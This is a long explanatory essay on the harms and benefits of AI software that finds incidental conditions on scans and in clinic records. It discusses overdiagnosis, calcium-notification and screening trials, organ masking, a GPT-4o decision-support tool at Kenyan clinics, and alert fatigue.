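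Kidney cancer is a good example because it is so often found by chance. Davenport writes that more than half of CT and MRI examinations show a kidney mass. In the United States, diagnoses of kidney cancer rose from 6.8 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 15.9 in 2019, mostly because scans picked up small masses, while the death rate barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.4. As with thyroid cancer in South Korea, that pattern points to overdiagnosis.

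Many of these patients had surgery. Davenport cites a study of 15 million older Americans in which each additional 1,000 people scanned was associated with four additional operations to remove a kidney. Of the patients who had the operation, 4.3% died within 90 days. If the additional operations were as dangerous as the others, that is about one death for every 5,800 additional people scanned, although some of those patients would have died anyway. The study compared regions of the country, and regions that scan more may differ in other ways. Surgeons also removed noncancerous masses, about 3,100 in 2000 and 5,600 in 2009.

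Guidelines make it hard to learn which masses were dangerous. Kwee and colleagues point out that doctors can only find out whether a finding matters by leaving it alone, but the advice for a solid kidney mass of 1 cm or more often leads to a biopsy, surgery or destroying the mass with a probe. If the patient then does well, the case looks like a success for early detection, even if the mass would never have grown.

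Some cascades have no natural end. Between 5% and 25% of adults over 40 have a small cyst in the pancreas of a type that occasionally turns into cancer, and most guidelines recommend scanning it every year. In a meta-analysis that Davenport cites, about 0.7% of patients developed cancer each year, which is probably an overestimate because the studies mostly followed people with larger cysts. Yearly scans can also easily miss the chance to operate, because pancreatic cancer grows so fast that surgeons may have less than a year to remove it. In one model, monitoring larger cysts in people over 60 generally added less than six months of life, and little more than one month for patients who were very old or ill. One month is a small benefit for a yearly MRI and the worry that comes with it, so these patients have less reason to accept the scans than a healthy 60-year-old with a large cyst.

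### Why doctors rarely leave a finding alone

Davenport argues that guidelines on incidental findings put too much weight on not missing a cancer and too little on whether finding it improves anyone's health. Advice on lumps in the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, supports this complaint. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of these lumps were cancer, but a 2009 American guideline recommended that patients who didn't need surgery have another scan after three to six months, then yearly scans for one or two years. A 2016 European guideline lets doctors stop after a single CT scan if the lump is smaller than 4 cm and looks benign. Some lumps produce excess hormones, so an initial check makes sense even if cancer is very unlikely.

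A doctor also has more to fear from missing something than from testing too much. According to *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings*, the benefit is clear when a surgeon removes a mass that everyone thought benign and it turns out to be cancer, but the harm to others from needless tests shows up only in studies of whole populations. The article reports that at one hospital, about one in ten scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs showed a clot, while one in four showed an unrelated lung nodule or enlarged lymph gland. At least 85% of such nodules are benign, but a doctor who dismisses them all will eventually miss a cancer.

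Patients' wishes matter too, though perhaps less than doctors' own worries. In the national survey, 59% of doctors who followed up their most recent incidental finding did so because it seemed clinically important, 44% because it was normal practice and 31% because they were concerned about being sued. Only 20% said the patient had asked for it. Concern about being sued was much more common than lawsuits over missed follow-ups. About a fifth of the doctors had faced a malpractice suit, and 11% of those, or about 2% of all the doctors surveyed, had been sued over a missed follow-up of an incidental finding.

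AI may increase that fear by creating a record of what the radiologist could have seen. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 American adults acted as mock jurors and read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient if AI had flagged the problem, compared with 50% if AI had missed it too. In the lung-cancer case, the figures were 79% and 64%.

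When the researchers also told jurors how often the software's flags were wrong, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. In the lung-cancer case it fell much less, possibly by chance. Hospitals might therefore protect radiologists somewhat by recording the software's positive predictive value next to each flag. But the participants only read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. The radiologists in the stories had also missed real disease, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who saw a small spot, explained the odds to the patient and agreed with them to leave it alone.

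Better guidelines can shorten cascades. *First do no harm* cites a project in which radiologists and other specialists agreed on a guideline for handling ovarian cysts found by chance. Afterwards, doctors followed the guideline in 80% of cases, up from 50%, and the share of patients who received too much follow-up fell from 34% to 10%. Following a guideline only helps if the guideline is sound, because doctors who follow an overcautious one will order more tests.

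### Trials that leave findings alone

There isn't enough evidence to write sound guidelines for most incidental findings. Davenport wants randomised trials in which one group of patients gets no aggressive tests or treatment, and told RSNA that "ignore" is a reasonable option to test in many populations. Active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a low-risk cancer and treat it only if it grows, is a precedent. It is already accepted for some small kidney tumours, though it involves repeated scans, which ignoring the tumours would not.

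Nabile Safdar, a radiologist at Emory University, agrees that doctors should avoid unnecessary tests, but he told RSNA that failing to identify and communicate a finding that needs follow-up is "one of the most serious failures of our system", especially when the patient then does badly. ACR's *Tracking Actionable Incidental Findings* (2022) describes a health system in Kansas where nurses search records for patients who may have missed a follow-up scan. Over three years, this helped 70 patients avoid a missed cancer diagnosis.

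Nasta, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department*, identified 53 patients with suspected tumours at an Italian hospital and found no follow-up plan in most of their discharge summaries. This is weaker evidence, because some of the tumours explained the patient's symptoms and so weren't incidental, and doctors may have given follow-up advice without writing it down.

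Safdar's warning is about findings that require follow-up, while Davenport doubts that doctors know which findings require it. A hospital can accept both positions by tracking findings carefully and helping to test whether some need tracking. Davenport, too, thinks radiologists should follow the existing guidelines until there is better evidence.

Kwee and colleagues doubt that enough people would join such a trial once they knew they had a potentially dangerous lesion. AI analysis could make recruitment easier because a hospital could ask patients for consent before their scans and then choose at random whether to run the software. Nobody would have to ignore a spot they already knew about. The trial would measure the effect of looking for extra findings, including the effects of all the follow-up, though radiologists would still notice some findings in both groups.

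A trial that asks patients to leave a known finding alone would need to start with the lowest-risk findings, such as adrenal lumps that look benign and produce no excess hormones. Breast lumps would be a poor choice because about four in ten of those found by chance are cancer.

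## Choosing who gets the analysis

Trials that leave findings alone would take years, but hospitals are installing the software now and can limit the harm by choosing whose scans it analyses. Public health officials have had rules for a similar choice since 1968, when the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by James Wilson, a British medical officer, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. The rules were meant for programmes that invite healthy people to be tested. They are relevant to software that measures bone on a kidney-stone scan because it also checks for disease in people who have no sign of it, although they were not invited for that test.

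### Ten criteria from 1968

Here are Wilson and Jungner's criteria, slightly reworded, with how each applies to software that reads existing scans for something nobody asked about.

1. *The condition is an important health problem.* Weak bones qualify, since about 20% of people who break a hip die within a year, according to Raja and Reddy. Most kidney cysts don't. Software that reports everything it can recognise will include conditions that nobody would have chosen to screen for.
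2. *Doctors have an accepted treatment.* They have one for high cholesterol. For a small pancreatic cyst they mostly have more scans.
3. *Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.* If patients already wait six months for a bone density scan, flagging more of them lengthens the queue for everyone, including those whose doctors had a reason to refer them.
4. *The disease has a recognisable early stage.* Calcium builds up in the heart's arteries for years before a heart attack. Pancreatic cancer may leave less than a year.
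5. *A suitable test exists.* Someone set up the scan for another purpose, so accuracy on purpose-made scans is not enough.
6. *People find the test acceptable.* The scan has already happened, but patients may still object to an analysis they never agreed to.
7. *Doctors understand how the condition develops if left alone.* Most incidental lesions, including liver spots, fail here.
8. *Doctors agree on whom to treat.* They have cut-offs for bone density, but not for most liver spots.
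9. *The cost of finding cases, including diagnosis and treatment, is reasonable beside other medical spending.* Software that runs for almost nothing meets only the smallest part of this, because most of the cost comes from the follow-up.
10. *The search for cases continues over time.* Software that reads existing scans sees one patient three times in a year and another never. Nobody chooses the interval.

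Later revisions added requirements for running a programme. In the WHO's *Bulletin* in 2008, Andermann and colleagues called for a defined target population, scientific evidence that the programme works, informed choice, equal access and an evaluation planned from the start. In 2018 Dobrow and colleagues merged the many lists then in use into twelve principles. The British screening committee is stricter than either and expects randomised trials to show that screening reduces deaths or illness.

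A defined target population is hard to apply to software that reads existing scans, because those scans come from whoever doctors sent to the scanner. Many of these people are seriously ill. *Coronary artery calcium score* (Patel and Williams, 2026), a review of calcium on chest CT, illustrates mild artery calcium with a scan of a patient whose breast cancer had spread. A flag on that scan would be correct, but a drug that prevents heart attacks over the next ten years would probably not help this patient.

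A programme that meets eight of the ten criteria can still be unjustified, because failing one criterion can mean failing another. If doctors don't know how a condition develops (criterion 7), they can't sensibly agree on whom to treat (criterion 8), and they have to improvise the follow-up to every flag. Those two criteria probably rule out more of what software can detect than the other eight together.

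### Measuring something every patient has

Perry Pickhardt's distinction between opportunistic screening and incidentalomas matters most for those two criteria. When a scan shows an incidentaloma, such as a spot on the liver, doctors have to find out what it is. They already know what an opportunistic screening result such as low bone density means, and they can compare it with the average for the patient's age.

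Measuring therefore avoids most of what happened to the 72-year-old woman with the liver spot. Mistakes also tend to matter less. If the software slightly underestimates bone density, a dedicated bone scan can correct it, and the patient hasn't spent a month thinking they have cancer.

But a measurement becomes a flag as soon as the hospital sets a cut-off. Hall (2026), in *SCCT*, reports on a study that compared software from the company Nanox with radiologists on 5,468 chest CTs. At a calcium score of 100, a common cut-off, the software and the radiologists classified 91.4% of scans the same way and about one in twelve differently. Ron Blankstein, a Boston cardiologist who worked on the study, told Hall that someone still has to check what the software has marked.

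Testing everyone for a finding that most people have can also turn most of them into patients. In the REACT study, which the European Society of Cardiology presented at its 2026 congress, researchers found silent atherosclerosis (fatty deposits in the arteries that cause no symptoms) in 57.1% of 16,808 adults aged 18 to 70 with no known disease of this kind. The blogger jamesstein18, in *When Pictures Create Disease*, describes a 65-year-old man whose CT report listed atherosclerosis. He had no symptoms, his estimated ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke was 5%, and he was already taking the drug that doctors would usually prescribe for such a finding. The finding could worry him and lead to more tests, but it could hardly improve his treatment.

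A patient who hears that the software found nothing wrong may also be more reassured than the measurement justifies. Raja and Reddy note that more than half of fractures caused by fragile bones happen to people whose bone density is normal or only moderately low.

So Pickhardt is right that measuring avoids the hunt for a diagnosis, but it doesn't prevent doctors from treating people who would have been fine anyway. Such a measurement only shows a raised risk, and most people with a raised risk never have the heart attack or fracture. How serious this overtreatment is depends on the treatment and which patients get it. Researchers know most about this for calcium in the heart's arteries.

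### Calcium on a chest scan

Calcium collects in the deposits that narrow the heart's arteries. Software measures it by adding up the area of the bright specks on a CT scan, giving denser specks more weight. The result, called the Agatston score, is zero if no calcium is visible. An ordinary chest CT isn't timed to the heartbeat as a dedicated heart scan is, so the heart is blurred. Even so, Patel and Williams cite a meta-analysis in which scores from the two types of scan were closely correlated (0.96). Blur or contrast dye can still hide small deposits, so a score of zero on a chest CT doesn't rule out disease.

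The case for looking for calcium on chest CTs is that a heart attack is often the first sign of heart disease, and millions of people have already had a scan that could have revealed the disease earlier. Patel and Williams estimate that about 24.5 million chest CTs were done in the United States in 2023. Across 94 studies, 52% of such scans showed calcium, and patients with it were about twice as likely to die over about the next four years as those without it. Blankstein says radiologists often ignore the calcium or mention it where it is easy to miss in the report.

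Calcium flags are mostly right because calcium is so common. *Digital health innovation and artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reports that when the most widely used algorithm flagged any calcium, it was correct 87–100% of the time, depending on the site. When the best of the seven chest X-ray products in Sheffield flagged lung cancer, it was correct 28% of the time.

Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*, tested what happens when patients and their doctors are told about calcium in the patient's coronary arteries. Their trial, NOTIFY-1, used old chest CTs from the Stanford health system. The patients had no known artery disease and no prescription for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and so helps prevent heart attacks and strokes. The software flagged 424 of 2,113 patients. The researchers kept 194 of them after checking the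 records, and a radiologist confirmed calcium in 173. The researchers assigned about half of the 173 to receive a notice, which also went to their doctors and included a picture of the calcium and the guideline's advice on statins.

Within six months, 51.2% of the patients in the notified group had a statin prescription, compared with 6.9% of the others. More of them also had tests for heart disease (15.1% against 2.3%). The extra tests were mostly stress tests, in which doctors monitor the heart during exercise. Patel and Williams report no increase in invasive angiography, an X-ray of the arteries using a thin tube.

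Of the 424 patients the software flagged, only 194 were suitable. Some of the exclusions may have been relevant only to a trial, but a hospital that automatically sent notices to everyone flagged would have contacted more than twice as many people, including some with no calcium.

A second Stanford trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, sent notices sooner after the scan. In *Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*, Dudum, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied statin prescriptions after notices about new chest CTs. The notice went to the patient and to their cardiologist, or their primary care doctor if they had no cardiologist. The trial had 202 participants, according to BiotechHunter's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*, which is enough to measure prescribing but far too few to show whether the notices prevent heart attacks.

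Blankstein and colleagues presented a larger trial, AI INFORM, in July 2026. Its single-centre results cover 660 people aged 40 to 75 with calcium on an earlier chest CT. The trial used software from Nanox, which helped fund the trial and has published the conference poster. Only the doctors received a notice, through an alert in the patient's record and an email.

| After 12 months | Doctor notified (325 people) | Usual care (335 people) |
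|---|---|---|
| Started or stepped up cholesterol treatment | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| Median LDL cholesterol, start to end | 121 to 104 mg/dL | 117 to 113 mg/dL |
| Non-invasive heart imaging | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| Invasive angiography | 3 people | 1 person |
| Deaths from any cause | 9 | 2 |

The fall in LDL, the cholesterol that builds up in artery walls, suggests that patients took the drugs they were prescribed. Heart imaging did not increase in AI INFORM, whereas heart testing did in NOTIFY-1. One possible reason is that NOTIFY-1 also sent patients a picture of their own arteries, which may have led some to ask for tests. Another is that doctors in AI INFORM may already test more, since about 17% of its usual-care group had heart imaging. If the picture led to the extra tests, a hospital could reduce needless ones by telling doctors first, but it would then be withholding information that most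 patients want.

The poster reports no difference in cardiovascular outcomes, and its conclusions don't mention the nine deaths against two. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But the researchers compared more than a dozen outcomes, and with a dozen independent comparisons, the probability that at least one would show a difference this unlikely by chance is roughly one in three. Five of the nine deaths had causes other than heart and artery disease, and much larger statin trials have found no increase in deaths. Chance is by far the most likely explanation, but the conclusions should still have mentioned the deaths, and the full multicentre study, which is still running, needs to report them.

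### How many heart attacks the notices might prevent

The lack of a difference in heart attacks and strokes in AI INFORM is not evidence against the notices either. In the large statin trials, lowering LDL by 39 mg/dL cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. Average LDL fell by 13 mg/dL more in the notified group than with usual care. That is a third as much, so it should prevent about 7% of events. If 1% of these patients have an event each year, 325 of them would have about three events a year, and the notices would prevent about a quarter of one event a year.

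Over ten years, 1,000 such people would have about 100 events, and notices would prevent about seven of them if the difference in cholesterol lasted. About 436 more people would start or step up treatment, or roughly 60 for each event prevented. The extra treatment may well be worthwhile, since statins are cheap and fairly safe. But most of the 60 would take a pill for years without benefiting, so Pickhardt's distinction doesn't remove the problem of correct findings that do no good.

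To detect a 7% reduction reliably, researchers would need to follow more than 50,000 such people for ten years. The largest trial now planned, UCLA's *Health Enhanced Artery Risk Tracking With Widespread Implementation and Screening Effort* (HEARTWISE), expects 120,000 participants with calcium on a chest CT and poorly controlled cholesterol. It will notify some of them immediately and the rest after six months. The trial should measure very precisely how notices change treatment, cholesterol and follow-up care, but a six-month delay between the groups is too short to show much about heart attacks.

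Stanford researchers have planned a trial of 40,000 people with a calcium score above 100 on a lung screening scan, with death, heart attack and stroke as the outcome. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* lists it as about to enrol, while Syfrah (2023) lists it as withdrawn. If it goes ahead, the results are due in 2032.

According to *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT*, the 2026 American guideline on blood lipids already recommends a statin even for people with a calcium score between 1 and 99, whatever their cholesterol, and directs doctors to take account of calcium found on ordinary chest scans. This gives calcium the agreed treatment policy that Wilson and Jungner wanted. It also means about half of the people who have a chest CT could qualify for a statin. British guidance, which Patel and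 Williams summarise, is more modest. Any calcium is a reason to review the patient's blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, but in someone without symptoms it is not a reason for more imaging.

### Inviting every man in an age group

Researchers in Denmark tested the broadest policy by inviting whole age groups to heart screening. Yee's *Cardiac screening including CT may not reduce mortality* describes the first DANCAVAS trial, which included about 46,500 men aged 65 to 74. The researchers invited 16,736 of them for a calcium scan, blood pressure measurements and blood tests, and 62.6% of those invited came. After a median of just over five years, 12.6% of the invited men and 13.1% of those not invited had died, according to the trial's report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Yee's table swaps the two figures). The difference could have been due to chance.

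Deaths seemed to fall more among the men under 70, so the researchers ran a second trial, DANCAVAS 2, with 31,268 younger men, aged 60 to 64. Again, 62.6% of the invited men attended. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports the results after a median follow-up of seven years.

| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started a statin | 44.3% | 30.3% |
| Started aspirin or a similar drug | 33.5% | 15.9% |
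| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Severe bleeding | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Death from any cause | 9.3% | 9.9% |

Only the increase in bleeding was clearly more than chance. Screening gave many more men a drug that works, but it brought little benefit, mostly for arithmetical reasons.

In DANCAVAS 2, more than a third of the invited men never came, and 30% of the uninvited men started a statin. The invitation therefore put only 14 more men in every 100 on the drug. In the American College of Cardiology's *STAREE* (2026), a statin reduced major cardiovascular events by 30% in nearly 5,000 healthy people over 70. The same effect in those 14 men would reduce events across the whole invited group by about 4%. The invited men did have 4% fewer events than the uninvited men, but the margin of error runs from a 12% fall to a 4% rise, so the close match is partly luck.

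The effect on total deaths is even weaker, because cardiovascular disease caused fewer than a quarter of the deaths among the men who were not invited. If screening prevented 4% of those cardiovascular deaths, total deaths would fall by about 1%, or five or six among the 5,946 men invited, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect. Similarly, people who took the drug in STAREE had fewer heart attacks and strokes but did not survive longer free of disability.

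Lindholt and Frost (2025), in *Outcomes of cardiovascular screening in men aged 60–64 years*, note that they designed DANCAVAS 2 to measure events over ten years, so longer follow-up may show more. They also estimate that men who attended screening were 17% less likely to die. This is weak evidence, because men who accept an invitation to screening tend to be healthier than men who don't, and adjusting for that is difficult. The same analysis found no clear fall in heart attacks and strokes, and heart screening could hardly prevent that many deaths without reducing them.

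In DANCAVAS 2, there were about nine more severe bleeds and four fewer major cardiovascular events per 1,000 men invited. Axel Diederichsen, who led the trial, says aspirin probably caused the extra bleeding, and he now advises using it very selectively in men of this age, even those with calcium in their arteries. The same scans followed by statins alone would probably have done much less harm. A hospital that copies a successful trial's analysis but lets each doctor choose the treatment may therefore get results like DANCAVAS 2's instead.

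The notification trials look far more impressive partly because they include only people with calcium. In NOTIFY-1, notices led to statin prescriptions for 44 more of every 100 patients with calcium. Notifying everyone with confirmed calcium would have led to about 77 more prescriptions among the 2,113 patients who entered the search, or fewer than four per 100. A health system deciding whether to run the software on everyone should use the lower rate.

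### Who gains from knowing the score

A calcium score is most useful for people whose treatment is in doubt. Suppose that doctors prescribe a statin above a ten-year risk of 7.5%. Suppose also that finding calcium doubles a patient's estimated risk and finding none halves it. Someone who starts at 3% moves to 6% or 1.5% and needs no statin either way. Someone who starts at 20% moves to 40% or 10% and should have one either way. The score can change the decision only for people who start between 3.75% and 15%.

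A study reported by Northwestern University (2026) similarly found that calcium scores were most valuable for adults at borderline or intermediate risk according to the PREVENT calculator, which estimates risk from facts such as age and blood pressure. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, a 2026 review, rated calcium scoring on seven criteria, including the strength of its predictions, its effect on treatment and fair access. It classed the scan as a test to consider when the result can change a decision about statins, not as a test for everybody.

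A calcium scan can also spare people a drug. In the CorCal trial, American researchers randomly assigned 5,772 people to advice on statins based either on a calcium scan or on a standard risk calculator. The European Society of Cardiology's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) reports that the calculator led to more than three times as many recommendations to start a statin. But only 23% of the people who received one because of the calculator kept taking the drug, compared with 62% of those whose scan had shown calcium. About the same number of people in each group therefore took statins as advised. After about four years, 2.7% of each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to open an artery.

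CorCal had too few events to show that the two methods are equally safe. According to Patel and Williams, ROBINSCA, a Dutch trial of 43,447 people, has also found that calcium scans lead to fewer drug recommendations and better adherence. Its results on heart attacks and deaths are still to come. If people do as well with the scans as with the calculator, the strongest argument for measuring calcium may be that doctors can prescribe drugs to fewer people.

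These scans were done specifically to measure calcium, which added cost and radiation. When a chest CT already exists, a hospital can reasonably measure calcium in people for whom a new scan would never be justified. Each notice still takes as long to answer, though, so notices should still go only to people whose treatment could change. For calcium, that would exclude people who already take a suitable dose of a statin or have a short life expectancy. The American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) calls the approach promising, but says radiologists, cardiologists and primary care doctors should first agree on a response that avoids unnecessary tests.

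### Weak hearts on an ordinary electrocardiogram

The case for running analysis on everyone is stronger for software that checks electrocardiograms (ECGs) for a low *ejection fraction*, which means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. People can have this for years without symptoms, and drugs can slow the decline. Even experts can't reliably see it on an ECG, but Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* that teams in several countries have trained software to detect it with high accuracy. An ultrasound of the heart, which is painless and uses no radiation, then confirms or rules it out.

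Yao and colleagues tested such software in the EAGLE trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the software's results or not. The software read ECGs from 22,641 adults with no known heart failure, whatever the reason for the ECG, and flagged 6% of them. Doctors who saw the results diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% of their flagged patients within 90 days, compared with 14.5% among doctors who did not see them.

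For every 100 people flagged, the software therefore led to five extra diagnoses and about 11 or 12 extra ultrasounds, or between two and three ultrasounds per extra diagnosis. That is a lighter burden than the follow-up scans at Duke. Half of the flagged patients had no ultrasound even when their doctors saw the flag, so the software could have led to more diagnoses.

EAGLE counted diagnoses, so it doesn't show that anyone lived longer. Some of these patients might have developed symptoms a few months later, been diagnosed then, and done just as well. But the follow-up is one safe test that usually gives a clear answer, and doctors can't offer that to a patient with an unclear spot on the liver.

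### Everyone, a selected group or on request

No finding discussed so far meets every condition for running an analysis on everyone. The ECG software comes closest and mainly lacks evidence about survival. If a finding fits different columns in different rows, the choice should usually depend on what follows a flag, because a bad response can harm people even when the result is correct, as aspirin probably did in DANCAVAS 2.

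| | Favours running on everyone | Favours a selected group | Favours running on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often flags are right | Often, even in people with no indication | Often only in a group that the hospital can identify, such as women over 50 | Often only in patients with a symptom or other sign |
| Whose care the result can change | Most people who have the condition | People near a treatment threshold | Patients whose doctor already has a question |
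| What follows a flag | One safe test or a standard treatment, agreed in advance | A treatment that helps some people and is wasted on others | A biopsy, an operation or years of scans, with no agreed rule |
| Harmless cases | Rare, or treatment costs the patient little | Less common in the chosen group | Common, or nobody knows |
| Staff time | Enough to answer every flag | Enough for the chosen group | Enough only for cases that someone sends |
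| Evidence | Trials in the general population show less illness or fewer deaths | Trials show better treatment in this group, and other trials show that the treatment works | Studies show accuracy in patients with an indication |
| Nearest example | Weak heartbeat on an ECG | Artery calcium; bone density in older women | Unclear liver spots |

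## Deciding which results to show

Whichever patients a hospital analyses, it can run the software in the background and set a rule for which results people see. The rule might show only serious findings, only those that contradict the clinician, or only those that somebody asks for. The hospital can also store results without showing them to anyone.

The simplest rule is to show only results that score above a threshold. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, acting on only the 100 highest-scoring of the 585 flags did more good than harm, but nobody would have seen 40 of the 90 true cases that the software flagged.

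Showing only disagreements can save little work. Suppose a radiologist reads the same scans first, finds 54 of the 90 true cases that the software flags, and does not repeat any of its 495 false alarms. The software would show her 36 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so only 7% would be right instead of 15%. Each correct flag is worth more, because she would have missed that case, but she still has to look at 531 flags instead of 585.

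Showing results on request avoids interruptions, but a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

### Blacking out organs

Kwee and colleagues would apply the rule before anyone looks at the scan. Software can remove the organs that don't matter, as in their kidney-stone example, or keep only those that do. For a patient with blood in the urine, the radiologist would see the kidneys, the bladder and the tubes between them. For a suspected stroke, she would see the brain and the arteries that supply it.

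The hospital would keep the full scan, much as a laboratory keeps the rest of a blood sample for a while in case the doctor needs another test. If the masked scan showed a tumour in the urinary tract, the radiologist would retrieve the full scan to see whether the cancer had spread.

Many abdominal diseases, and even pneumonia, can cause the same symptoms as appendicitis or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). For patients with these symptoms, Kwee and colleagues would leave the abdominal organs and the base of the lungs visible on the scan and remove only the bones, which almost never explain the symptoms.

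One objection is that a mask can hide treatable disease. Kwee and colleagues consider a 60-year-old heavy smoker whose scan, done to investigate blood in the urine, also shows the bottom of the lungs. This patient qualifies for lung cancer screening, so a nodule there might be worth finding. They reply that proper screening includes help with quitting, an explanation of the possible harms and a centre with experience of lung cancer, and that nobody has arranged any of this. These are good reasons not to call the scan screening, but they don't show that the patient is better off if nobody sees the nodule.

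Masking is much easier to justify for some organs than for others. Adrenal lumps found by chance are rarely cancer, but breast lumps found that way often are, so hiding the breasts on a chest CT would be hard to defend. A mask for kidney-stone scans also hides the bones, but software could still measure bone density on the archived scan and report only that measurement.

Masking is also legally risky. Radiologists are expected to examine everything on an image, so a patient whose tumour was behind the mask might well sue. Kwee and colleagues think masking will be legally safe only once it is standard practice, and that lawyers and insurers may first want a very large study showing that patients do better with it. They propose trials that randomly assign patients to masked or full scans. They also suggest letting each patient choose, since most patients want to hear about everything.

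### A background check at clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a severity threshold on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that reviewed a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to check every visit in the background.

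*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

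Penda needed several attempts to get the rule right. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature. Penda had also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick after testing showed that, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

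In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 106 clinicians and almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (one fewer for every 14). Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

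Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days later, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

The pop-ups alone made little difference. AI Consult also ran unseen for the clinicians without access, so Penda could measure what share of visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not.

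The doctors' ratings also show how well the colours separated good decisions from bad ones.

| Final colour | Diagnosis had an error | Treatment had an error | Choice of tests had an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The threshold made sense for diagnosis and treatment, where red alerts marked the visits most likely to contain errors, but the colour was useless for the choice of tests. A green tick was weak reassurance, since the doctors found errors in a third of the treatment plans that had one.

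### The randomised trial

A larger question is whether fewer errors on paper make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

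Reviewers again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better in the AI group. The failure rate was only 2%, so patients had little room to benefit, and the trial could easily have missed a small improvement. Such averages can hide cases like one reported by Michigan Public (2026), in which a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

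Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so more coaching might have helped.

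### Alert fatigue

People ignore alerts in other systems even more often. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact badly. Clinicians overrode about 80% of the warnings on average, and between 55% and 96% in individual studies. Many overrides are sensible, for example when the doctor already plans to monitor the patient. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that patients are at risk.

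*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for the cause of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance did not fall with the number of patients they saw, or over time after a new reminder was introduced. The number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than how long clinicians have been receiving them.

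If extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance, clinicians may act on fewer reminders when a hospital sends more. Suppose clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they get three per visit. They act on 60 reminders per 100 visits. With four per visit, acceptance falls to 14% and they act on 56. With five, it falls to about 10% and they act on 49. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change anyone's alerts, so the real effect may be smaller. The possible loss is still a good reason to remove repeated reminders before adding new ones.

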